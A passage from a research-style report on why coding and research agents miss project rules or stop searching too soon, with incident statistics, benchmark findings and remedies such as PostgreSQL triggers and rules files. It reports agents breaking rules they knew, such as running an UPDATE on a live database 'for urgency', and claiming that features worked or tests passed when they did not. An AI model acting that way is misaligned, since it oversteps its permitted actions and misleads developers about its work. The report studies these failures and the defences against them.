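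The 38.3% looks at first like a measure of this report's subject, but it counts only constraints that the developer had stated in the conversation. The labels for causes are more useful:

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.5% |
| Impossible to determine from the log | 26.9% |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.4% |
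| Acted before gathering enough of the project's state | 11.1% |
| Did more than the developer requested | 9.5% |
| Lost earlier context | 4.3% |
| Followed its own default against a stated preference | 2.4% |

The shares add up to 106% because some episodes have two causes. The fourth row covers information the agent never gathered, and the sixth covers information it had and lost. In one example from the fourth row, a developer asked for more tests, and the agent wrote one for a function that interprets years. The test expected 1961, but the function returned 1936. The agent had misunderstood what the function did, and the failing test exposed the mistake at once.

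By this count, agents ignored instructions more than three times as often as they acted without enough information. That ratio is probably too high, because a developer who has stated a rule is well placed to notice when the agent breaks it. If neither the developer nor the agent has the rule in mind, nobody complains and the episode isn't counted. The developer in the ledger example would have been satisfied with the corrected invoices, so the session would have added nothing to the table. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method records constraint violations more completely than errors that developers quietly work around.

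The labels are also unreliable. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model agreed with the experts' final verdict on the cause in 72%, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other in only 65%. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords, and the agent changed the configuration in a way that destroyed the existing user accounts. Later it proposed changes that would have destroyed them again. The episode is labeled as an ignored instruction, yet according to the description the constraint "should have been inferred once user data loss became visible". That fits the later attempts, but at the first deletion the agent apparently didn't know that its change would replace the accounts.

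In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, and in 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, so disasters like the one at PocketOS are a tiny fraction of what goes wrong. In 91.5% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pointed it out, and in 3.0% it corrected itself unprompted.

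The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of episodes involving constraint violations or misreporting grew, while the share involving wrong diagnoses of the project shrank. Since 41% of the wrong diagnoses came from acting too soon, agents may have got better at reading before they act. But Tang and colleagues don't report a trend for the causes, and a change in the mix of tools or users could also have shifted the shares.

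### One developer's log

Christopher Meiklejohn, who is building a social app for live music with coding agents, has kept a database of their mistakes. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reported 64 incidents by early April. This is one person's record of one project, and the agent made the entries at his request. An incident can have more than one label.

| Type of failure | Incidents |
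|---|---|
| Shipped without testing | 31 |
| Knew the rule and broke it | 19 |
| Hid or swallowed an error | 13 |
| Didn't consider how people use the app | 11 |
| Didn't verify an assumption | 9 |

Meiklejohn had corrected the agent before and it could explain each rule, so the rule-breaking label is based on more than a guess about its memory. On 2 April he told it that a concert had started and the app still listed the show as "scheduled". The agent connected to the live database and ran an UPDATE to change the status. It had a rule in its memory that every database change must go through a migration, and when he challenged it, it replied that it had put urgency first. The command has the same form as the one in the ledger example, so the two commands alone don't show that only this agent had the rule.

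The next evening's failure came from a migration written with Cursor that lacked the venue's exact name. It added eight shows at the "St. Augustine Amphitheatre", but the database already had the venue as "The St. Augustine Amphitheatre". The migration checked for duplicates by comparing names letter by letter, so it found none and created a second copy of that night's concert. The copy had no start time, so the app assumed 7 p.m., half an hour too early, and switched the copy to "live" first. People who had signed up for the real show received no notification. Meiklejohn found 288 such duplicates in the database, which had built up over several weeks without an error message.

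This is another example of the vocabulary problem, since the two names differed only by the word "The". Whoever wrote the migration did suspect that duplicates might exist, because they included a check for them. But the check didn't account for how the existing data spelled the name, which a look at the list of venues would have shown.

*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a post from May, mentions the opposite mistake. A migration treated shows with the same band, date and venue as duplicates and merged them. Bands sometimes play twice in one day at festivals, and for those shows the migration silently destroyed the record of who had attended. The code did not need to state that bands can do this. The evidence was in the data, but to find it an agent would have had to look for counterexamples to a rule that seemed obviously true.

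The log grew by 22 incidents in one week of late April and by 34 in the next. In 27 of those 56, the agent claimed that something worked and Meiklejohn then found that it didn't. He usually found out by opening the app and clicking through it, so he would probably miss an error that left every page looking normal, and it would go unlogged.

### What developers report about missing context

Surveys reach more people but depend on what developers believe went wrong. The largest figure comes from Qodo's *2025 State of AI Code Quality* (2025), which surveyed 609 developers. Of those who used AI for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), 65% said the assistant "misses relevant context". For testing, writing and reviewing code, the figure was about 60%. Among developers who thought AI made their code worse, 44% blamed missing context.

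Qodo sells AI tools for checking code and promotes context awareness as part of the solution, so it has an interest in a high figure. The survey also predates the current agents, and many of the assistants it covered relied on the user to supply the files. "Misses" could mean that a tool never opened a file, or that it opened the file but didn't apply its contents. The figure shows little more than that developers widely recognised the problem in 2025.

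Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools, mostly at large technology companies, and then surveyed 80 more. One of the six main challenges they identified is tacit knowledge that agents can't access, meaning what people on a team know but haven't written down. This differs from the incidents, where an agent could have read the state file, the Railway documentation and the links between SAM's tables.

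## Studies of research agents that stop searching too soon

Agents that search the web, survey literature or run experiments have to decide whether there is more to find, just as a coding agent does before its first edit. This decision is often easier to study in research agents, because researchers can use questions with known answers to check whether the agent searched far enough.

### Why a complete list is harder than a single answer

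An agent looking for a single answer can usually tell that it has finished when a candidate meets every condition in the question. This test isn't enough when a question asks for every match, such as all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles vaccination rate of at least 85%. The agent can check that each country on its list belongs there, but those checks don't show whether the list is complete.

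The chance of missing at least one item also grows with the length of a list, as it does with the length of a task. An agent with an independent 95% chance of finding each item will find all ten items on a list only about 60% of the time.

The vaccination question is one of 900 in *DeepSearchQA*, which Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues published in January 2026. Some questions have a single answer and others ask for a set. The best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent, answered 66.1% of the questions exactly right. In 10.3% it found everything but added wrong items, and in 10.0% it found nothing correct. In the remaining 14% or so, it found some of the right items but not all. GPT-5 Pro answered 65.2% exactly right but more often found nothing correct (14.1%), and about 13% of its answers were incomplete. When the researchers sampled the Gemini agent eight times per question instead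 of once, the share it got exactly right rose from 67.2% to 85.7%, so the agent was able to find much of what it missed in a single run.

These scores don't show how often an agent stopped too early, because the benchmark grades only the final answer. An agent could also return an incomplete list because it found an item and wrongly rejected it. One of the paper's examples of a "stopping criterion failure" is actually a filtering mistake. GPT-5 Pro had to list the botanists with papers in an Oxford library who had never held a certain professorship. It found the botanists but didn't remove those who had held the professorship.

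When asked about the punctuality of American airports, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, said it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, went on to other sources, and answered part of the question.

### Stopping at the first acceptable result

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) recorded where agents stopped searching. They built nine simulated online marketplaces and wrote shopping tasks in which exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every stated preference. Each marketplace has two versions with the same products and prices. One is neutral, and the other uses common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement and a ranking that favours certain products. The favoured products never include the best one.

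The five hardest tasks each have 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. In the neutral version, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs. With the sales techniques switched on, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on page 1 and buying a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

The 90% doesn't prove that the agent normally reads 88 pages, because the neutral version may have shown it the best product sooner. In a test on smaller catalogues, the researchers found a problem besides early stopping. They moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top, and the agent looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. The agent had usually looked at the product before the move too, so the slot also changed how it judged the product.

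Li and colleagues read 200 runs and found that agents often wrote that they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs. Such a statement therefore gives a user little help in judging whether the search was thorough.

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on updating software documentation, a task closer to coding. The agents, which included Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, received a project and either a code change or a complaint about the documentation, and had to update whatever pages needed it. The researchers audited 1,267 of the agents' patches and found that in 30.1% the agent had edited the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date. In 33.1% it had missed decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead.

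Answering "Which pages does this change affect?" requires a complete list, and an outdated page doesn't make a test fail. The agents had access to all the documentation, so they could have found the pages they missed.

### What happens when an agent has to continue

In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) tested whether an agent that stopped searching early would have gained anything by continuing. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one article. Before the search, their program has a list of the facts the question requires. After each round of searching, a second small model checks whether the retrieved sentences support every fact on the list.

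On 511 of the questions, the agent stopped before it had support for every item on the list. The researchers then made it continue until it had covered the list or searched eight times. Exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, rose from 0.162 to 0.323 on these questions.

Most of the gain came from questions where the missing support was found. Accuracy rose by 26.2 percentage points on those questions, compared with 2.7 where it wasn't found. Always using all eight rounds gave 0.311, so searching after the facts were covered added nothing. The list of facts in these tests came from HotpotQA's annotations, but a list that a model wrote from the question alone worked nearly as well. Across all 1,000 questions, the gain was 7.1 points with the model's list and 8.2 with the annotations.

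The 3-billion-parameter version of the same model instead searched too long, using its whole search budget on 87.5% of the HotpotQA questions. Stopping it as soon as the list was covered cut its searches by 45% and lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 0.306 to 0.297.

This search was easy because the agent looked through a handful of paragraphs that were certain to contain the facts. When the researchers had the smaller agent search all of Wikipedia instead, the checker found full coverage for only 6.4% of the questions, down from 67.6%. On the open web, an agent told to continue until everything is covered would therefore often continue until its budget runs out.

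### Two attempts at open-ended AI research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) reports two case studies in which an agent had days instead of minutes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, the central question from each of two research papers that weren't yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and graphics processors for experiments. An author of each original paper graded the result on a conference's six-point scale. The results scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

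Pilot runs had shown that agents explored too little, so the researchers told the agent not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The instruction made little difference. In the first study, on how far one can control the personas of language models, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried the first, got some positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

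In the second study, the agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. With more than 100 hours left, it began to argue that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, who had worked on the same problem, called this "a huge leap".

The agent settled on an approach in one run because something had worked, and in the other because several things had failed. It kept working in both, spending days on further experiments, robustness checks and revisions to its drafts. The researchers' AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs ended with less than half of the model budget spent. Similarly, a coding agent that writes more tests for a bad design puts all its extra effort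 into an approach it has stopped questioning.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers in mind, knew that an AI had written the results. The agent had to deliver a paper and could not give up, which may have pushed it towards a negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they have released their logs so others can check their interpretation.

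They repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began a larger test of one candidate only when most of the money was gone. The resulting paper was no better, so too little exploration can't be the whole explanation for the poor results. This agent arguably explored too much for its budget.

### Training an agent to stop, or refusing to let it

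One response is to train the model to recognise when it has enough information. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of examples that differ in one needed piece of information. The pairs help avoid a problem with simply showing the model many searches that ended at a good moment, which might teach it the wrong lesson, such as stopping when the conversation is long.

Their main test is medical diagnosis, in which a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient. The training data come from conversations about 1,233 problems, and the method has four steps:

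1. After each answer from the patient, a separate model tries to diagnose the illness from the conversation so far. Repeated attempts give a success rate for that point.
2. The researchers look for an answer that raises the success rate by at least 50%. They label the conversation up to that answer "stop".
3. They replace the last question and answer with a different one, chosen so that the success rate falls below 30%. They label this version "continue".
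4. GPT-4o writes a reason for each label, and the researchers train a small model on the conversations, reasons and labels.

The two conversations in a pair are equally long and nearly identical, so the model can tell them apart only by whether the decisive fact is there. A model trained without the pairs became more likely to stop as conversations got longer, whatever they contained. In the three conversations the researchers plotted, the model trained with pairs was most likely to stop just after the informative answer. On 102 test conversations, half altered to remove that answer, training with pairs raised the share of correct decisions from 57% to 85%. Adding the written reasons lowered it to 66%, although the researchers found signs that the reasons helped the model on unfamiliar cases. CaRT also worked on mathematics problems, where the model had to decide when to stop thinking.

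Applied to code, the method would depend on how one measures success. If success means passing the tests, the agent in the ledger example succeeds without reading the append-only comment, so step 2 would never identify the comment as the decisive fact. The training would then teach the agent to stop searching where it did. To teach it to keep searching, someone would have to build tasks around rules they already know and count a broken rule as a failure.

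Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, leave the model unchanged and have a separate program control when the search stops. The program launches the agent and waits until it goes idle or reports that it has finished. The program then sends a summary of the evidence to a second model and can reopen the run with an instruction to continue. A prompt can't do this because the agent reads it at the start and gets no further turn once it has stopped.

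The loop was tested on Hermes, an agent running GPT-5.5, with the task of improving a formula for how much land burns each year. With a demanding prompt alone, the agent tended to stop after one shallow pass, and adding a paragraph that urged it to borrow ideas from other fields didn't change that. In one run with the loop, the program rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent test combinations it hadn't tried. The extra search found nothing better, and the run ended with the original formula. In another run, the program kept the agent from stopping at an improvement too small to distinguish from noise. The evidence is limited to a few runs and doesn't show how often such a loop changes the outcome.

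The Codex run in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used a similar loop. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, the loop gave it a new review and resumed the work. The resulting paper had many of the same faults. Reopening a run ensures that the agent does more work, but it may just keep developing the idea it already had.

The shopping study had more success with a tool that the agent could call before buying, where it had to argue from the evidence that its search was complete. With this tool and a written specification of the request, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 12 of 15 runs on the hardest tasks. When Li and colleagues put the same advice in the prompt instead, the model did so in 2 of 15. With the tool alone, it did so in 10 of 15.

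### Failures after the evidence was found

There is also good evidence that early stopping is a minority of the problem. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, published in August, collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models on hard web-search questions, some of them from DeepSearchQA. Annotators read each run and assigned the earliest error that led to the wrong answer to one of six causes:

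| Cause | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | The agent compared, kept or dropped possible answers badly | 27.2% |
| Search coverage gap | It never looked for or opened the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | It accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Unverified source | It relied on a source without checking it | 16.5% |
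| Misbinding | It attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | It answered without evidence, for none of the reasons above | 3.0% |

By this count, more than three-quarters of the failures had a cause other than failed retrieval. In a quarter of all runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

The 22.8% does not include every run in which the agent stopped too soon. When an agent settled on the first candidate that fit some of the clues, the annotators usually labelled the cause as candidate mismanagement, even if more searching would have found the right one. They also discarded runs in which the environment prevented the evidence from appearing, for example when the search engine returned nothing. Only one annotator labelled each run, so there is no measure of how often two annotators would agree on the cause.

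Across the eight models, the median number of tool calls per failed run ranged from five to 75. Coverage gaps made up 29–33% of failures for the models that searched least and 16–19% for those that searched most, which more often failed by mishandling candidates and conditions. Liang and colleagues conclude that more exploration moves failures to a later stage instead of removing them.

The shares alone don't establish that. Suppose a model has 100 failures, 30 of them coverage gaps, and more searching turns 15 of those 30 into correct answers. Coverage gaps then fall from 30% of failures to 18% (15 of 85), and the other causes have a larger share even though no failure has shifted from one cause to another. The comparison is also between different models, not between small and large search budgets for the same model. It does support the more modest conclusion that an agent that searches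 a great deal can still fail in many ways.

### Searching on after useless results

Other agents keep searching when they should stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool secretly broken to return unrelated paragraphs. On a separate copy of each conversation, they asked the model whether the latest result was useful. The models called the results useless 97–100% of the time.

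After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents usually kept searching, giving an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114, evidently from memory.

Some persistence is sensible, since a new query might work and the agent didn't know how many steps it had. But when the researchers stated a limit of eight actions, the small models mostly answered on the eighth, and when the limit was 16, they answered on the sixteenth, so their stopping followed the limit rather than the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, and it also often used all its actions.

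Turning on reasoning can also switch the same model from one fault to the other. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B answered only 11% of the questions for which the tool never worked. With reasoning on, it answered 97% of them from memory, but when the tool was broken for only the first two searches, it answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

Writing the rule "answer after five useless results" into the prompt had at most a partial effect. When the scaffold enforced the rule by removing every option except answering, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8% across six test conditions, one of which had no failures.

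### How both kinds of finding can hold

An agent that stops after one page and an agent that keeps searching through useless results both have a stopping rule that depends on the wrong thing. Much of the evidence fits the explanation that agents stop when they have something they can present as an answer. The shopping agent had an acceptable product on page 1, while the agents with the broken tool had no such answer and kept searching until the budget ran out. In Qin and Xie's pilot, Codex searched more than twice as much when its starting files were plainly irrelevant, which also fits. The explanation is incomplete, since the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in Roh and Han's study had opposite faults on the same questions.

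The SearchAuditor result is also compatible with this, because an agent that accepts its first plausible candidate has stopped considering alternatives, whether an annotator calls that a gap in the search or a mistake in handling candidates.

The findings about acceptable results are the ones that apply most directly to code. A coding agent often has a plausible edit after reading a few files, and passing tests then make the edit look finished. In the ledger example, the agent never got a string of useless results, because its two searches returned everything it needed to write a working UPDATE.

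The broken search tool is a closer parallel for an agent that does look for rules. Such an agent might search for "append-only", "immutable" and "do not edit", find nothing, and have to decide when to give up. Stopping after five empty searches would save effort, but because of the vocabulary problem it would be a poor test of whether a rule exists.

The figure of 22.8% shouldn't be applied to coding agents, because every question in that study stated the conditions that the answer had to meet, and every failed run gave an answer that the researchers could mark as wrong. A coding agent that breaks a rule no test covers would count as a success, so the annotators would never see its run. The finding that locating the evidence often isn't enough does apply, and it agrees with the experiments in which coding agents broke rules they had been given.

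Unlike the web, a code project has a finite number of files, so an agent can list them all and see which ones it hasn't opened. Searching for a function's name will also return nearly every place that uses it. This makes questions like "which files does this change affect?" easier to answer completely than most questions in DeepSearchQA. But "which rules apply to this change?" remains open-ended, because a rule needn't contain any particular name to search for.

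A coverage check like the one in *HALT* could help with that question only if someone first lists what the agent has to find. If the list for the tax correction had included "how this project corrects entries it has already posted", neither of the two Python files the agent opened would have supported it, and the check would have sent the agent back to look. But whoever wrote the list would have had to think of that item, which is the same difficulty an agent has in estimating the value of reading further.

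## Tests of remedies

Remedies for missed rules differ in how much they depend on somebody suspecting a gap. A database that rejects the UPDATE stops the agent even if nobody suspects one, but asking a colleague helps only if the agent or its user thinks to ask. The table starts with the remedies that depend least on suspicion. Its second column uses the four points at which an agent can lose a written rule: failing to retrieve it, dropping it from the context, misreading it or overriding it.

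| Remedy | Losses it can prevent | Main cost | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database permissions and triggers | All four | Someone has to know the rule and encode it | Only of similar checks, in a few runs |
| Checks generated from written instructions | All four, for rules in the instructions | False alarms, 29% more time per task | Yes, scored by its own checks |
| Rules files | Never retrieved | About a fifth more money per task, and upkeep | Yes |
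| Notes beside the relevant code | Never retrieved | Upkeep in several places | Only of placement within a document |
| A separate exploration pass | Never retrieved | Extra work by the model | Yes, but not with rules |
| Several independent searches | Never retrieved | The full price of each search | No |
| Impact analysis | Never retrieved | An index of the project | Yes, for finding tests |
| Questions to a person | Never retrieved, misread | The person's time | No, only an estimate |
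| Independent review | All four | A second model or person | One, which found no benefit |

### Making the database refuse

In PostgreSQL, an administrator can take away the right to change or delete existing rows from the account that the agent uses, here called billing_app:

```sql
REVOKE UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE ON ledger_entries FROM billing_app;
```

The agent's UPDATE would then fail with the error "permission denied for table ledger_entries". This works only if billing_app doesn't own the table, because an owner can grant itself the rights again.

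The message gives no reason, so an agent could take it for a problem with its login, which is how the PocketOS deletion began. A trigger, which is a function that the database runs whenever a certain event occurs, can return an explanation:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION refuse_ledger_change() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'ledger_entries is append-only'
    USING HINT = 'Correct an entry by inserting a new row.';
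END;
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER ledger_append_only
BEFORE UPDATE OR DELETE OR TRUNCATE ON ledger_entries
FOR EACH STATEMENT EXECUTE FUNCTION refuse_ledger_change();
```

The same UPDATE now produces this:

```
ERROR:  ledger_entries is append-only
HINT:  Correct an entry by inserting a new row.
```

The agent learns both the rule and the permitted alternative without opening the old migration. If the test suite builds its database from the migrations and one of them creates the trigger, the agent's script fails in the tests, before it reaches the live data.

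A test could also enforce the rule if it checked more than totals. It would store a row with 200.00 of tax, run the correction, and check that the row still holds 200.00 while the invoice's total has become 50.00. But the team would have to write such a test before knowing which corrections the team will need. A general check could reject any new file that contains "UPDATE ledger_entries", though it would miss a change made through the Python class LedgerEntry, which needn't mention the table's name. The trigger catches both kinds of change because they run the same database operation.

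Database protection also works against an agent that has read the rule and is willing to break it, like the one that ran an UPDATE on Meiklejohn's live database because a concert had started. It fails if the agent has, or can find, an account that can remove the protection. A person also has to lift the restriction for legitimate exceptions, such as a legal duty to erase a customer's data.

The closest evidence on this kind of enforcement comes from Aliabadi's *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026). He studied his own repository of notes and scripts, which three agent tools edited daily for six weeks, and replayed some of the agents' past mistakes with and without the fix. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to add a new skill to a project whose documents mentioned the number of skills in several places. Without an automatic check, it left at least one outdated number in each of three runs.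 With a check that rejected the commit and listed the wrong lines, it corrected every number in two runs and declined the task in the third because of an unrelated rule. The result is only suggestive because it rests on five completed runs.

Aliabadi's repository also had a guard that inspected commands before they ran. It blocked all four attempts to overwrite the shared history and 13 of 19 recursive deletions. But it missed `git reset --hard` when other options came between `git` and `reset`, and it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command. Guards that match the text of a command will always have this weakness, but a trigger doesn't because it acts on the operation itself.

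### Turning written instructions into checks

Writing a check for every rule by hand takes work. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automates it for rules in files such as AGENTS.md:

1. The program splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. A model then rewrites the rule so that it makes sense alone. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only.
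2. A model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, code patterns, structural rules that software can verify, and design principles that need judgement.
3. Claude Code writes a small Python program for each rule in the first three groups, and ContextCov confirms that the program runs.
4. While the agent works, ContextCov intercepts its commands and examines its edits. If a check fails, the agent gets an error that quotes the rule.

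Microsoft's instructions for VS Code prohibit the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov puts a wrapper in front of the real npm program. If an agent tries the command, the wrapper refuses it and points the agent to the approved procedure.

Sharma tested ContextCov's feedback on 300 real bug reports with GPT-5.2. Every agent had AGENTS.md in its context. The share of final patches that broke no rule that the checks could detect rose from 67.0% with the file alone to 88.3% with the feedback. The agent also fixed more of the bugs with the feedback (57.3% instead of 53.0%), but the average task took 422 seconds instead of 328.

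The first comparison is biased in favor of ContextCov, because one group of agents had already received feedback from the same checks that scored the patches. Some of the checks are also wrong. People examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and judged 83% genuine. The result for bugs doesn't have this problem, because the projects' own tests determined whether the bugs were fixed. Extra attempts don't explain that result, because another group of agents got just as many rounds of feedback from a reviewing model and fixed no more bugs than the agents without feedback.

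ContextCov can't turn design principles into reliable checks. One of Microsoft's principles prohibits a component from using another component's storage keys. Software can't easily tell which keys belong to which component, so ContextCov relies on a model's judgment and issues a warning without blocking anything. These rules account for 93 of the 788 checks. ContextCov also applies ambiguous rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm" leads it to block three competing programs everywhere in the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder.

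ContextCov would miss the append-only comment because it reads instruction files, not old migrations. If someone copied the comment into AGENTS.md, ContextCov would probably have to enforce it by intercepting the command that runs the script, because its bundled parsers cover five programming languages but not SQL.

### Rules that arrive without a request

If AGENTS.md had mentioned the ledger, that information would have been in the agent's context from the start. Two studies from early 2026, often quoted for and against such files, seem to disagree.

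In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report evidence in favour of these files. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from ten projects, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 17%. The researchers checked in 50 of the results that the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't test whether the changes were correct.

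*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how rules files affect coding agents, using Claude Code, Qwen Code and two models in Codex. The tasks were 300 established bug reports and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written a rules file. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files raised the cost per task by 20–23%, and developers' files by about 19%.

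The two studies conflict only on effort, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, while the new tasks in the other study averaged 119 lines and went up to almost 2,000. On a small job, knowing the right command in advance may save more work than reading the file adds. On a larger one, agents with a file ran more tests and read more files, which costs money. The measures also differ. Lulla and colleagues found a saving in time and in the text the model wrote, but the median amount of text it read went up slightly, and a cost in dollars includes both the text read and the text written.

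Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests that the two studies disagree because one used Codex and the other used Claude. That can't be right, since Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, and its cost rose too. In Khatri's own experiment of 288 runs on three projects, Claude Code passed 53–56% of the time and Codex 53–59%, whether they had no context file, the whole file or a set of documents to open as needed. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Khatri also read the near-misses and found that the agents had failed at the programming, not because they lacked a fact that the file could have supplied.

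These results reveal little about the ledger rule, which no test covers. Gloaguen and colleagues' data on agents' behaviour are more relevant. Agents used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. But they did not reach the relevant code any sooner when the file included an overview of what is in each folder. So a rule in the file has a good chance of working, but a description of where things are probably won't lead the agent to a rule elsewhere.

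The content of a guidance file may matter more than its existence. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents solved more bugs with guidance that the researchers had refined through trial questions than with generic guidance or none.

A team can also put the rule beside the code it governs. If the scaffold loads a folder's rules file only when the agent reads something in that folder, a rules file in db/migrations would not have loaded, because the agent never opened a file there. The agent would have seen a rules file in billing or a comment above the class LedgerEntry. The best evidence for this placement is Grynets and colleagues' experiment on rule position, though position affected only one of their two models. A scaffold could also show the rule automatically whenever a command mentions ledger_entries, but Aliabadi's similar reminders,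 which appeared after edits, had no controlled test.

### How rules files grow and go out of date

If a line in the rules file usually works, it makes sense to add another after each mistake. In a survey of 99 practitioners for *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), 78% reported changing rules to correct an AI's errors, typically by adding a prohibition. The researchers also assessed 160 rule changes in open-source projects. The average compliance of the projects' files rose from 49% to 72% after a change, but developers may have corrected the files themselves, so the rule may not have caused the improvement.

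*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life. Developers seldom removed instructions one at a time. Two-thirds of all disappearances happened when somebody cut at least three-quarters of the file at once, and the file then grew again.

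The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why the instruction is there. Testing each line separately doesn't show whether it is safe to remove, because two lines may prevent the same mistake, and each then looks unnecessary while the other remains. To be certain, a developer would have to test every combination of lines, which is 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, for the median file of 39 instructions.

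The proposed remedy is to record the reason for each instruction next to it, in a comment that maintainers see and the working agent doesn't. Chakrabarti tested this in a simulation where a model maintained a set of instructions for 51 rounds, learning only which hidden requirements had failed. The instructions ended up 211% larger than the reference set without comments and 1.4% larger with them. Both versions met 44% of the requirements, so the comments kept the instructions short but didn't make them work better. But in a small test on real repositories, pruning with the help of such comments improved instruction-following by 17.7%.

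Length alone may not do much harm, since McMillan found no effect on compliance up to 500 lines. Contradictions are a more certain danger. In Dhuri's experiment, two clashing rules lowered Codex's score by a third. In 11 of 36 steps where the agent had failed more than half of the hidden tests, it reported success with all tests passing. Those were its own tests, which it had written to fit its reading of the rules.

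Outdated rules are another danger. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had committed 73.8% of rule files once and never changed them again. Their own fix is a single sentence that makes agents follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation. It worked well when the documentation was wrong, but they didn't test it when the code was wrong. If earlier scripts in the billing project had changed ledger rows, that sentence could lead an agent to do the same even after reading the append-only rule.

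The rule text in Aliabadi's repository grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 by day 18. Two days later Aliabadi cut it by hand to 11,877 words, about a third less, but by day 41 it had grown to 15,122. A limit on the size of AGENTS.md shrank that file from 3,543 words to 1,435, but much of the text moved into skills and subfolders, where an agent has to open a file to get it. A size limit can therefore bring back the problem the rules file was meant to solve, which is that agents miss constraints they never read.

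Outdated documentation was the most common type of failure in Aliabadi's log, with 48 of 118 entries, although 35 of those came from a single day of audits. Aliabadi had three models audit an old copy of the repository that contained 47 known outdated statements, to find out how many they would detect.

| Model | Average share found in one audit |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% |
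| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% |

Opus may have done worse than Sonnet because it left the reading to Haiku subagents. At least 93% of what each audit reported was correct, so the audits are worth running, but they miss half or more of the problems. The true share they find may be even lower, because 22 of the 47 statements came from an earlier audit by a model. The models did best when one current file contradicted another. Five of the statements could be recognised as outdated only from the project's history, and the nine audits together found two of those.

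The replays also suggest that some rules become unnecessary. In three runs without the rule against it, Sonnet 5.5 never repeated an old mistake about a superseded decision. Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary and testing the rule again when the model changes. That makes sense for rules about an agent's habits, but not for the append-only rule, which comes from tax returns and still applies when the model improves.

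### Searching more widely

Rules files help with rules that somebody has already collected. To find the others, an agent has to search further than the task seems to require. In Roh and Han's study, forcing an agent to continue doubled its accuracy, but the researchers knew which facts were missing.

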